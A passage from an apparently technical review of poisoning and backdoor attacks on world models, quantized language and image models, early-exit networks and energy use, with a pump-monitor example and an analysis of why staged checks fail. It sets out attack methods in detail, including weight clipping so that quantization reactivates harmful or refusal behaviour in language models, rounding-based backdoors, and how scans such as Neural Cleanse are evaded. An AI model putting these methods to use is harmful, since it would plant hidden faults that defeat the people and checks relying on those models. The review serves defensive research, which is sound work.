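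Rathbun and colleagues then tested the program in the original simulator, without the world model. When the trigger was present, the agent headed for the bottom right corner and failed. Otherwise it solved the task as well as programs trained on clean data. The effect was clear across five training runs, though the researchers show it in a chart and don't state a success rate.

The attack depends heavily on the world model's design. Another world model, r2Dreamer, generated plausible scenes even from an image of pure noise, so the attacker couldn't make its predictions collapse. Rathbun and colleagues had to add a term that exploited r2Dreamer's estimates of future reward, and to alter 25% of the starting images. On one of the two tasks, the distance between the program's action and the attacker's target then fell from 1.41 to 0.51 when the trigger was present, with no loss of performance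 when it was absent.

### Uneven results for generated video

The same researchers attacked Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a world model that takes starting images and a written instruction and generates a video of a robot following the instruction. They altered the images to override the instruction. For example, a developer asks for a video of a robot putting a toy train into a gift box, and the generated video shows the robot putting in a bomb.

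Rathbun and colleagues tried this with nine dangerous objects and judged 20 videos for each by eye. Averaged over the objects, the attack succeeded at the following rates, with the range in brackets:

| Camera position | Vague instruction | Specific instruction | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar to the model | 42% (5–100%) | 26% (0–95%) | 1% (0–10%) |
| Familiar to the model | 15% (0–50%) | 4% (0–25%) | 0.6% (0–5%) |

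The gun was the easiest object, and oil on a stove was among the hardest. In the stove scenes, the training data always showed the robot picking up one of two other objects, and the model seldom did anything else, even when the researchers directly asked it to. The developer can write specific instructions to reduce the risk, but the attacker supplies the recordings and can choose an unusual camera position.

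The success rates don't count some damage from failed attacks. Many of these attacks produced videos in which objects appeared from nowhere or the scene changed completely. Such videos don't teach a robot to do anything dangerous, but they are useless as training data.

Rathbun and colleagues did not train a robot on any of these videos. The intended targets are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Training one on generated video requires another model to infer the movements shown, and the one they used did not work on their new scenes. Even without an attack, the videos sometimes showed a robot gripping objects in impossible ways. They call the result a proof of concept and leave carrying the attack through to such robots for future work. All their attacks assume that the attacker can compute gradients through the victim's world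 model, which is realistic for a publicly released model but not for a private one.

### Poisoning the updates of a world model

Tampered data can also change the world model itself. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) considers a developer who trains a world model on a large dataset and regularly updates it with data from a deployed robot or edge device. An attacker with access to the device's data logs can change the recorded outcomes of some actions. To plan, the victim simulates 512 possible sequences of actions, three steps ahead, and chooses the one with the best predicted result. Small prediction errors can matter a great deal, because they can make a worse sequence look best and lead the planner to choose it.

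The attack, SWAAP, first searches for a harmful version of the world model that leads the planner to bad choices but predicts almost as accurately as the original. It then selects the recorded outcomes that disagree most with this version and changes them so that the gradient of the training loss points towards it. After initial training on a million clean steps, the attacker altered 10% of 5,000 recorded steps.

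The researchers tested twelve simulated tasks and measured the score the agent achieved. These six show the spread of the results:

| Task | Clean | Random changes | SWAAP | Model replaced outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, running | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Humanoid, walking | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Robot arm, soccer | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 | 1,555 |
| Cheetah, running | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |
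| Robot arm, pushing | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |
| Robot arm, stacking cubes | 170 | 137 | 141 | 106 |

SWAAP lowered the average score by 4% to 25% across the twelve tasks. In most of them it did more harm than random changes to the same share of the data, but it did less in pushing and slightly less in stacking. The last column shows the loss an attacker could cause by installing the harmful model directly. SWAAP caused 43% of that loss for the running dog and only 17% for the walking humanoid, so controlling the data again did much less damage than controlling the model.

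The clean scores appear to come from the world model before its update. Updating on only 5,000 steps might lower the score a little even with clean data, so the table may overstate the effect of the poison.

The changes were hard to detect. On the pushing task, Hu and colleagues used a standard detector that adds up prediction errors over time. It scored 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it caught 8% of the poisoned sequences at a false-alarm rate of 6%. When they let the attack make more conspicuous changes, the detector scored 0.86.

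On the walking humanoid, the poisoned agent did worse with a defence called TRIM than without it. TRIM repeatedly discards the data that fits the model worst, in this case 20% of the data, and trains on the rest. Hu and colleagues suspect that it discarded clean data and kept the poisoned data, which the attacker had designed to fit well. That would have raised the share of poisoned data in what remained.

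The attack requires more than access to a sensor. In the main experiments, the attacker knows the world model's weights and how the developer updates it, and alters the compressed internal representation that the model computes from raw readings, rather than the readings themselves. A preliminary test altered raw observations without exact knowledge of the victim's weights, but the researchers describe it only as a step towards relaxing these assumptions. They also found that the attack weakened when the same number of altered steps made up a smaller share of the update.

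SWAAP also involves only one round of poisoned updating. Its results show that the corruption survives training and affects behaviour, but not that the harm grows with later updates. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reaches the same conclusion about both world-model attacks. It says that to demonstrate the full loop, researchers would have to follow an attacked system as it acts, collects new data, learns from that data and acts again. The pump arithmetic describes the same loop, since the monitor's error determines which windows it learns from next.

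Wang and colleagues also point out that the attacks damage different parts of the system. SWAAP changes the world model, so a developer has to restore an earlier version and retrain anything that has since learned from the altered model. The reinforcement-learning attack by Rathbun and colleagues corrupts the control program trained inside the world model but leaves the world model itself unchanged, so checking or reinstalling the world model wouldn't help.

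## Amplification when the model is compressed and deployed

Quantization alters almost every weight slightly, and these changes can add up to a different decision, even though engineers expect conversion to leave a model's behaviour unchanged. Suppose one unit in the pump monitor's network receives two inputs, both equal to 1, with weights 0.24 and −0.26. The unit fires when its weighted sum falls below −0.05. At full precision the sum is −0.02, so the unit does not fire. Quantization with a step size of 0.1 rounds the weights to 0.2 and −0.3, so the sum becomes −0.1 and the unit fires.

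The decision changed because rounding lowered both weights by 0.04. In an ordinary model, rounding moves about as many weights up as down, so most of the errors cancel. If a unit has 100 inputs equal to 1, random rounding errors typically shift its sum by about 0.3. If all 100 errors are in the same direction and have the maximum size of 0.05, they shift it by 5. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 4 makes the rounding step 17 times finer, but coordinated errors can still shift the sum by about 0.3, as much as random errors do at 4 bits.

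### How an attacker coordinates the errors

A quantization-conditioned backdoor stays inactive at full precision and becomes active after quantization. It works because many different weights round to the same number. With a step of 0.1, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2, and every weight between −0.35 and −0.25 becomes −0.3. If a unit adds one weight from each range, its sum after rounding is −0.1, whether its full-precision sum was −0.2 or almost 0. Someone who trains the model can therefore choose full-precision weights that give it one behaviour before quantization and another after.

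Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, do this in three steps, building on a 2024 attack by Egashira and colleagues. They first train a model that misbehaves openly. For each weight, they then work out the lowest and highest values, L and U, that round to the same number. Finally, they retrain the model on clean data until it behaves well, and keep every weight inside its interval:

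w ← clip(w − η·g, L, U)

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the clean data and η is the learning rate. If a training step would move a weight from 0.24 to 0.31, the clip sets it to 0.25 instead. The repaired model's weights therefore round to the same values as those of the openly malicious model, and quantization undoes the whole repair.

An earlier method needs only one round of training. Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, trained a network f while simulating its quantized version Q, and minimised a loss with three parts:

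L(f(x), y) + λ Σ [α L(f(x*), y) + β L(Q(x*), y*)]

The first part trains the full-precision model to give the correct label y for an ordinary image x. The second trains it to give the correct label even when the image contains the trigger (x*). The third trains the quantized model to give the attacker's label y* for the same triggered image. The sum runs over the bit-widths the attacker wants to cover, and λ, α and β balance the parts.

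### Results from 2021

Hong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small white square as the trigger. In their study, the attacker knows the victim's data and network and retrains the model before the victim downloads it. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Network | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | Harm at full precision → 4 bits | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
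| VGG16 | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% | 19 → 86 points | 4.5 |
| ResNet18 | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% | 1 → 90 points | unreliable |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% | about 0 → 90 points | undefined |

The definition requires a comparison with a clean model, so the ratios of the raw success rates (3.3, 8.8 and 10.9) don't meet it. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a clean model that ignores the square should choose the target class about 10% of the time. The last two columns subtract this 10% at both precisions, assuming that quantization doesn't change the clean model's rate. Only VGG16 has enough harm at full precision for a meaningful factor. The same calculation gives 69 for ResNet18, but its harm at full precision is only about one percentage point.

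The attack on VGG16 had no effect at 8 bits, so a compromised model may become dangerous at one quantization setting but not another. The compromised models also kept their accuracy on ordinary images better than clean ones did. At 4 bits, the compromised MobileNetV2 scored 79.8% and a clean one 66.8%, so an engineer choosing between them by accuracy after conversion would pick the compromised one. Perhaps it scored higher because the attacker's training had already simulated quantization.

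A different attack by Hong and colleagues may matter more for a fault monitor. It needs no trigger and makes the quantized model fail on one class. At full precision, the compromised ResNet18 recognised 98.9% of images in the chosen class. At 8 bits it recognised none of them, while its accuracy on the other nine classes was 92.4%. A monitor that stopped recognising one type of bearing damage in this way would still catch most cases of the other types.

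Pruning can activate a backdoor too. Suppose one large weight of 0.6 pushes a unit towards the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, and twenty small weights of −0.03 cancel it. Pruning the small weights leaves the large one unopposed. Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, trained networks whose backdoors became active after pruning or 8-bit quantization, with success rates above 90% in most settings. Their attacker has full control of training and knows which common compression tool the victim will use, but doesn't know which sample images the victim will use to set the ranges for quantization.

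### Language models

Most recent work on these attacks concerns language models, and people run the smaller ones on phones and laptops. The harmful behaviour usually needs no trigger in the input, but researchers still call it a backdoor and treat quantization as the trigger.

In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) tested a repair method against three such attacks on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The ranges below cover all combinations of model and attack.

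| Behaviour | Full precision | After quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts the attacker's content into answers | 0–0.7% | 16–99% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0–3.3% | 11–100% |
| Complies with harmful requests | 0–15% | 78–92% |

The upper ends of the quantized ranges come from the attack in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026), which had the highest success rate for every model and behaviour. All three attacks use the clipping method described above. In each, the attacker manipulates a model's weights and publishes the model, but doesn't control how others quantize it.

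Seo and colleagues also tested a newer attack that adds a few very large weights instead. For example, if a group of weights lies between −0.35 and 0.35 and the quantizer stores them as whole numbers from −7 to 7, the step is 0.05. Adding a single weight of 7 raises the step to 1, so all the original weights round to zero. If those weights were suppressing a harmful behaviour, it appears after quantization.

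In an August 2026 study, Dardini and colleagues examined an attack on English-to-Ukrainian translation. The attacker publishes a model that confuses friend and foe only after quantization, so that a report of approaching friendly forces becomes a report of hostile ones. Neither of the two models tested made this error at full precision. They reversed 56% and 83% of the friend-or-foe terms at 8 bits, and 82% and 85% in a 4-bit format called NF4.

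BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, fell by 2 to 6 points after quantization. The results table does not include a clean model quantized the same way, but ordinary rounding is unlikely to swap "ally" and "enemy" in most sentences. The test sentences may have made the attack easier, because the researchers generated both the test and training data from templates with a limited military vocabulary.

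### Whether the effect transfers between quantization methods

An attacker who publishes a model usually has to guess how other people will quantize it, and a wrong guess can defeat the attack. In the first example, using a step of 0.08 instead of 0.1 leaves the weight of 0.24 unchanged and rounds −0.26 to −0.24. The sum is then 0, and the unit stays inactive.

Dardini and colleagues prepared both translation models for 8-bit quantization and then quantized them in other ways. These are the shares of friend-or-foe terms that the models reversed:

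| Model | 8 bits, as planned | NF4 | INT4 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB | 84.0% | 46.3% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| M2M100 | 86.4% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

NF4, INT4 and FP4 all use 4 bits but space the available values differently, so the number of bits doesn't determine whether the attack survives. NLLB reversed 84% of terms at 8 bits in this test and 56% in the main test, so the outcome also seems to vary with training details.

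An attacker can succeed more often by leaving the model's word representations and output layer out of the repair. In the researchers' tests, this raised NLLB's rate under NF4 from 46% to 72%, with no measured loss of translation quality, but raised M2M100's rate only from 5.5% to 7.3%. They also tested two other language models trained to give politically slanted answers after 8-bit quantization, and the slant disappeared under NF4.

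Results for image models are also mixed. Hong and colleagues found that a backdoor prepared for quantizers with a separate scale for each channel also worked on quantizers with one scale per layer, but not the other way round. The backdoor succeeded about 99% of the time at 8 bits against two methods that remove extreme values before rounding, but about 25% of the time against a third method, which chooses scales to minimise the rounding error. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), which proposes a way to remove these backdoors, reports that a later attack, PQBackdoor, transfers better between methods.

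A factory that picks an unusual quantizer might therefore escape an attack by luck. But many manufacturers use the default settings of a few popular tools, and an insider at the company or its supplier would know which settings to prepare for.

### Can poisoned data alone do this?

In every attack described so far in this section, somebody other than the victim trains or retrains the model. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which attacks a popular file format for quantized language models, states that such attacks assume the attacker controls both the dataset and the training procedure. The pump's contractor controls neither. The contractor can use a worn bearing and a motor to add misleading recordings, but can't add a term to the loss function or clip weights to an interval.

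No published work appears to demonstrate a quantization-conditioned backdoor planted by poisoned data alone. In the closest studies, which test ordinary backdoors that are already active at full precision, quantization mostly left the backdoors unchanged or weakened them.

Hussain, Alipour and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the Effects of Quantization on Trojans in Code LLMs*, fine-tuned two language models to turn questions into database queries. They added an eight-word phrase to half of the training questions and a command that deletes a table to the matching answers. They trained the models on this data in the normal way and quantized them afterwards. Hong and colleagues had earlier used a similar method as a baseline, adding the white square and the wrong label to 20% of the training images.

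| Model | Success, full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | Amplification factor, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 26.5% | 27.8% | 23.7% | 0.90 |
| Code Llama | 78.5% | 76.5% | 56.5% | 0.72 |
| VGG16 | 96.2% | 96.1% | 88.3% | 0.91 |
| ResNet18 | 98.3% | 97.5% | 34.9% | 0.28 |
| MobileNetV2 | 97.7% | 99.5% | 94.3% | 0.96 |

The factors for the two language models are more reliable because Hussain and colleagues also tested clean versions, which never produced the command at any precision. The small rise for Llama-2 at 8 bits could be due to chance, and a repeat with different data showed no consistent change. The drop for Code Llama appeared in both runs. The factors for the image models are again based on an assumed clean rate of 10%. The MobileNetV2 factor is not very informative because the model's accuracy on ordinary images had fallen to 15.2% at 4 bits.

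In a separate test by Hong and colleagues, quantization changed the attack success rate of 40 ordinary backdoored networks by 7 to 12 points, compared with up to 90 points for networks trained with their special method. Hussain and colleagues also describe earlier work in which quantization made most existing poisoning attacks less effective.

These results don't rule out creating a dormant backdoor through data alone, because nobody in these experiments tried to. An attacker could conceivably build a model with a quantization-conditioned backdoor, then choose data that steers the victim's training towards it. SWAAP similarly altered a world model's training data to move its weights towards a harmful version, but it achieved only part of that version's damage, even with detailed knowledge of the victim's weights. The backdoor would also require every important weight to end up inside a narrow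 interval. This seems far out of reach for someone who controls one accelerometer.

The attack is more realistic in federated learning. Hong and colleagues simulated 100 devices that trained a shared image classifier, with an attacker in control of five of them. After 2,000 normal rounds, those five began to send updates computed with the special loss function. Within 350 rounds, the backdoor's success rate at 4 bits rose from 20% to 81%, but it stayed below 20% at full precision. The attacker doesn't need to control the central server or the other 95 devices. But the five devices must run the attacker's training code, so tampering with their sensors would not be enough.

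### A backdoor that conversion software creates

*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents QURA, an attack that needs no access to training. The attacker hides malicious code in the quantization tool. The victim gives the tool a clean model and a small set of sample data, as such tools normally require, and gets back a quantized model with a backdoor.

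QURA chooses which way each weight rounds. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.24 would normally become 0.2, but QURA can store it as 0.3 instead. It first designs a trigger that already pushes the model slightly towards the attacker's answer. For each weight, it then calculates whether rounding up or down would strengthen the trigger's effect and whether that would harm ordinary accuracy. If one direction serves both goals, QURA fixes that direction. If the goals conflict, it gives the backdoor priority for a small share of the weights (3% for image models at 4 bits) and rounds the rest to protect accuracy.

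| Model and dataset | Trigger success before quantization | QURA, 4 bits | QURA, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.1% | 87.8% | 35.1% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 2.9% | 99.9% | 61.3% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 100.0% | 99.2% |

At 4 bits, accuracy on ordinary images was at most one point below that of normal quantization in all three cases. The attack is weaker at 8 bits because each rounding choice moves a weight by a smaller amount. To compensate, the code has to favour the backdoor for 20% of the conflicting weights, which lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 3 points. The attack also needs the designed trigger. With a plain trigger of the same size, the success rate for ResNet-18 at 4 bits was only 3.3%.

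QURA inserts its backdoor only at conversion, so it does not meet the entry condition for a cascade from sensor data. The trained model had no fault to amplify, so the increase from 2.1% to 87.8% measures how well the conversion software created one.

Engineers often take the sample data from the same sensors as the training data, but an attacker using QURA doesn't need to tamper with a sensor, because QURA's code adds the trigger to the samples. An attacker who could corrupt only the samples could influence only the ranges and rounding choices of a non-malicious tool, which would give them much weaker control.

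### Models that can stop early

Some edge systems save time by using a model's prediction before all its layers have run. Engineers attach small classifiers to the inner layers, and if one produces a prediction with a high enough confidence score, the device uses it and skips the remaining layers. A cheap device can run the first few layers and send only the difficult inputs to a server.

*Mind Your Heart* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor that activates when the victim adds these extra classifiers. The attacker attaches temporary classifiers and trains the early layers to make any input with the trigger look like the target class. The attacker also trains the later layers to correct this, then removes the temporary classifiers. The published model gives normal answers even when the trigger is present, because every input passes through the correcting layers. When the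 victim adds new classifiers and trains them on clean data, inputs with the trigger can exit before the correction.

The researchers report high success rates on three network designs and four image datasets. The attacker again retrains the whole model and needs some data similar to the victim's, but does not influence how the victim trains the new classifiers. This attack changes neither the precision nor the number of weights, so a dormant fault can also depend on which layers run. Like the quantization attacks, it is not evidence that tampered recordings alone could have the same effect.

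### Harm to energy and battery life

Sponge poisoning is an attack during training that makes a model use more energy on every input, with no trigger. The model can drain the battery while still giving correct answers. The attack targets chips that save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. These savings are substantial in many networks because a large share of the intermediate values, called activations, are exactly zero.

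Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, changed the training objective so that it rewards activations that are not zero. Each activation a contributes the following amount to the reward, where σ is a very small number:

a² / (a² + σ)

If σ is 0.0001, an activation of 0 contributes nothing, one of 0.1 contributes 0.99, and one of 1 contributes almost 1. Training therefore gains almost as much from making an activation slightly nonzero as from making it large. The small values barely affect the model's answers, but the chip can't skip them as it does zeros.

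The researchers measured the result on a simulated accelerator. The energy figures are shares of what the chip would use if it skipped nothing.

| Network and dataset | Energy, clean | Energy, poisoned | Increase | Accuracy, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 75% | 92% | 1.23 times | 92.3% → 90.9% |
| VGG16, traffic signs | 71% | 96% | 1.35 times | 93.3% → 93.2% |
| VGG16, faces | 63% | 98% | 1.57 times | 77.1% → 79.7% |

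The attack can only remove the energy savings from skipping, which limits how much it can increase energy use. For the face model, the limit is 1 / 0.627, or 1.59 times the original energy use, and the attack came close to it. If running the model accounts for 20% of a battery-powered device's energy use, raising the model's share to 1.57 times its original level would shorten battery life by about 10%.

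The 1.57 figure compares a poisoned model with a clean one on the same chip, so it is not an amplification factor. On hardware that performs every multiplication, the two models should use about the same energy. The harm appears only when the model moves to a chip that skips zeros, so the amplification factor for this move is undefined, as it is for a dormant backdoor. Quantization might reduce the harm, because an activation of 0.01 rounds back to zero if the step is 0.05.

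In the attack that Cinà and colleagues call poisoning, the attacker changes the training updates for a small share of the examples and leaves the images unaltered. A dishonest training service or a participant in federated learning could do this. Attacking 5% of the updates worked about as well as attacking 15%. Someone who controls only a sensor can't change the training objective, so the contractor couldn't carry out this attack either.

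Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, tried the attack on real phones, again assuming that the attacker takes over outsourced training. They ran a small image model, MobileNetV3, continuously for about half an hour and recorded how much of the battery it used:

| Attack strength | Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 (newer chip) | Snapdragon 845 (older chip) |
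|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | 17% | 18% |
| 10 | 20% | 19% |
| 20 | 21% | 18% |

The researchers conclude that newer chips are more vulnerable because they have more advanced accelerators, and they draw no firm conclusion about the older one. But their electrical measurements support the effect only weakly. On the newer chip, once the phone had warmed up, the clean model drew an average of 6.3 watts and the most strongly attacked one drew 7.1 watts, but the attacked model finished in 34 minutes instead of 37. Multiplying power by time gives about 14.1 kilojoules for the clean model and 14.4 for the attacked one, an increase of 2%. For a second model, MobileNetV2, the same calculation gives about 1% less energy under attack, although the battery display showed a rise from 16% to 20%.

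Phone batteries report their charge coarsely, and the phones slowed down when hot, so neither measurement is precise. The results also show no consistent delay. The simulation gives good evidence that sponge poisoning can cancel the energy savings of a chip that skips zeros, but the phone experiment does not establish how much extra energy the attack uses on real devices.

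## Why checks made stage by stage can all pass

A stage check examines the output of one pipeline stage by itself. The factory could run five of them on its pump monitor: a screen of the recordings, an accuracy test after training, a scan for backdoors before conversion, a second scan after conversion, and a test of incoming data on the device. The argument that a compromised monitor could pass all five has these premises:

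1. Poisoned recordings can look plausible, so a screen of the training data can let them through.
2. A poisoned model can keep its clean accuracy, so an accuracy test can pass it.
3. A fault can be inactive before conversion, so a scan of the full-precision model can miss it.
4. Conversion can remove the signal that a scan relies on, so a scan of the converted model can miss the fault too.
5. A small device may be unable to afford a check at run time, so nothing catches the fault in use.

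Researchers have found evidence for each premise, but each premise is only that something can happen. The conclusion requires a single attack for which all of these things happen, but the accuracy test may catch an attack that gets past the data screen.

### Poisoned data that looks plausible

In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (January 2026) tested data screening on regression models, which predict a number instead of a class. They used four public datasets covering loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and household appliance energy use. Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not which filter the victim uses, and balances damage to the model against the risk of detection.

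The experiments measured each filter by how much it reduced the poisoned model's error. If the error is 0.10 without the filter, a drop to 0.08 is a gain of 20%, and a rise to 0.12 is a gain of −20%. When the attacker gave most weight to avoiding detection, most of the filters had a negative gain, so the victim would have done better without them. Even when the attacker cared only about damage, some filters helped only when the share of poisoned data was low, for example below 15%. Neural networks were harder to protect than linear models.

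Several of these filters, including TRIM from the walking-humanoid test, discard the data that fits the model worst. But the model is also trained on the poisoned data, and enough of it can shift the model so far that clean data fits worse than poisoned data. The filter then removes clean points instead. This happened to TRIM in an artificial example with about 24% poisoned data, even though the researchers had given it the exact number of poisoned points.

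However, making poisoned data look plausible weakens the attack. With no filter in place, the more weight the attacker gave to avoiding detection, the lower the model's error was. A filter can therefore limit the harm even if it catches nothing, as long as the attacker expects one and holds back.

Some screens also did better. BayesClean, proposed by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, estimates how uncertain each prediction is and rejects data that lies too far from the prediction given that uncertainty. It doesn't need an estimate of the share of poisoned data, and it beat most other screens when that share exceeded roughly 20 to 30%. DUTI, which compares the training data with a small trusted set, also did well on three of the four datasets. The factory could create such a set by recording a few bearings that a technician has just inspected.

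Results for images also depend on the dataset. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) tested 15 backdoor defences in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*. On ImageNet, only Meta-Sift, which selects clean training data before training starts, kept attack success at 1% or less while preserving useful accuracy (roughly 66% to 80%). On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, models trained with Meta-Sift had a clean accuracy of only about 12%.

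The regression attack is also unlikely to pass both checks. It may pass the data screen, but it raises prediction error in general, so a test on clean data should reveal it.

### Poisoned models that keep their clean accuracy

There is strong evidence that backdoors get past accuracy tests. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) built a backdoor that activates when the victim converts the model with TensorFlow Lite, Google's tool for small devices. One of their clean networks classified 93.44% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The backdoored version scored 93.56% before conversion and 93.26% after it, while the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 97.5%. A 0.3-point drop in accuracy would give an engineer no reason to investigate.

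However, engineers can test more than average accuracy. Measuring accuracy for each class would have exposed the model that classified nearly all trucks as cars. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, has chapters on two ways to scan the model itself. Weight analysis checks the model's weights for traces of a backdoor, and trigger inversion searches for a pattern that changes the model's answers. The premise therefore shows only that an accuracy test is not enough, and leaves open how well the scans work.

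Tampering at a sensor can also affect the test data. Suppose the factory takes its 1,000 test windows from the same weeks as its training data, and 30 of them, all labeled "healthy", come from the worn bearing that the contractor installed. A poisoned monitor that accepts them is marked correct on all 30, while a sound monitor that raises the alarm loses 3 percentage points of accuracy. An engineer who chose between the two monitors by this test would pick the poisoned one.

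### Scans that run before conversion

Neural Cleanse, a widely used scan, works by trigger inversion. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign any image to that class. This normally takes a large patch, but a backdoor offers a shortcut, so the attacker's target class needs an unusually small one. The scan measures how unusual each patch is:

index = |patch size − median size| / MAD

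MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of the patch sizes from their median. Many versions multiply MAD by about 1.5, which lowers the index by a third. The scan flags the model if an unusually small patch has an index above 2.

Ma and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on three networks trained on three image datasets each. They chose a white square as the trigger because it is the easiest kind to detect. As in Dardini and colleagues' attack, the victim receives a model that the attacker has retrained to keep the backdoor inactive until conversion.

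| Version of the model | Backdoor | Models with an index above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision, before retraining | Active | 6 of 9 |
| Full precision, as the victim receives it | Inactive | 1 of 9, and the scan named the wrong classes |
| After conversion to 8 bits | Active | 4 of 9 |

The scan of the full-precision model failed because the backdoor was inactive at that stage, so the trigger had no effect on the model. A better scan of the same kind would fail for the same reason.

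An inactive backdoor is a serious problem for a factory that downloads a model from a stranger. It is much less of a problem for one that trains its own model on the contractor's recordings, because tampered recordings alone are unlikely to produce an inactive backdoor. The scan has a fair chance of finding an ordinary backdoor at full precision.

An engineer may also be able to disable an inactive backdoor without detecting it. In *Nearest is Not Dearest*, Li and colleagues (2024) present EFRAP, a method that rounds the weights that matter most to the backdoor to a value other than the nearest one, while keeping the network's intermediate values close to the original. This breaks up the coordinated rounding errors that the attack depends on. They report that EFRAP defeated the leading attacks of this kind with little loss of accuracy.

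### Five defences on quantized models

The obvious remedy for a backdoor that conversion activates is to scan the converted model. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested how defences perform on converted models. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and another on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images in 43 classes. They put a 3-by-3-pixel white square on 10% of the training images and relabelled those images as the target class. This creates an ordinary backdoor, which is already active before the model is converted.

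They then applied five defences to each model at three precisions. Neural Cleanse searches for small patches. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for groups of unusual examples in the values the network computes just before its last layer. STRIP blends an input with other images and checks whether the model's answer stays the same, which tends to happen when a trigger determines the answer. Fine-Pruning looks for parts of the network that stay inactive on clean data.

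| Dataset and precision | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Defences that detected the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full | 90.8% | 99.8% | Neural Cleanse |
| CIFAR-10, 8 bits | 90.8% | 99.8% | None |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 52.7% | 91.0% | None |
| GTSRB, full | 96.0% | 99.4% | Neural Cleanse |
| GTSRB, 8 bits | 96.0% | 99.4% | None |
| GTSRB, 4 bits | 95.6% | 99.3% | Neural Cleanse |

The backdoors survived conversion to 8 bits but did not become stronger. If a clean model reacts to the square equally rarely at both precisions, the amplification factor is 1, so conversion did not turn this poisoning into a cascade. But the number of detections fell from 2 of 10 at full precision to 0 of 10 at 8 bits.

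Pandey and Ye tested five defences, four of which failed even at full precision. The fifth worked on two models at full precision but stopped working after 8-bit quantization. Their conclusion that 8-bit quantization neutralises all the defences they tested therefore rests on that one tool.

The four failures may be weak evidence about those defences. Pandey and Ye attribute them to untuned standard settings, but their written protocol suggests another cause, because it gives each defence only the model and a set of clean data. Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and STRIP all try to tell poisoned or triggered examples from clean ones. If they received only clean examples, there were no poisoned or triggered ones to detect.

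### Why every class gave the same patch size

The details of Neural Cleanse's failure are odd. These are the patch sizes it found on CIFAR-10, where class 0 is the attacker's target:

| Precision | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Median of all classes | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 215.6 | 296.5 | 275.9 | 282.1 | 15.4 |
| 8 bits | 27.9 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 0.0 |
| 4 bits | 222.9 | 284.9 | 189.5 | 246.1 | 33.9 |

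At full precision, the index for class 0 is (282.1 − 215.6) / 15.4, or 4.3, well above the threshold of 2. At 4 bits, it falls to 0.7. Class 2, which has no backdoor, looks more suspicious at 1.7, but neither class exceeds the threshold. At 8 bits, all ten classes have the same patch size, so the index is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Pandey and Ye attribute the 8-bit result to the effect of rounding on Neural Cleanse's search, which follows gradients to find small patches. They argue that rounded weights create flat regions and jumps, so the search ends at the same poor solution for every class. If so, rounding to 4 bits, which is much coarser, should have disrupted the search at least as much. But at 4 bits, the patch sizes still differed between classes, and the scan still caught the backdoor on GTSRB.

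A simpler explanation is that the quantization software may have left most of the model unchanged. Pandey and Ye produced their 8-bit models with PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which converts linear layers but not convolutional ones, according to PyTorch's *Quantization* documentation. A ResNet-18 consists almost entirely of convolutional layers, with a single linear layer at the end. In the forum thread *How could I quantize models recursively and load the quantized model*, a user who tried the same function on the larger ResNet-50 found that only the last layer had changed. Another user, babak_hss, reported in *Cannot quantize nn.Conv2d with dynamic Quantization* that a convolutional layer stayed unchanged even when explicitly selected for conversion.

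The last layer of a ten-class ResNet-18 has 5,120 of the network's roughly 11 million weights, or about 0.05%. The "8-bit" model was therefore probably almost identical to the full-precision one, which would explain why its accuracy and attack success rate matched the original's to the last reported digit. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures would also have given nearly the same results for both models, because both methods use values computed before the last layer.

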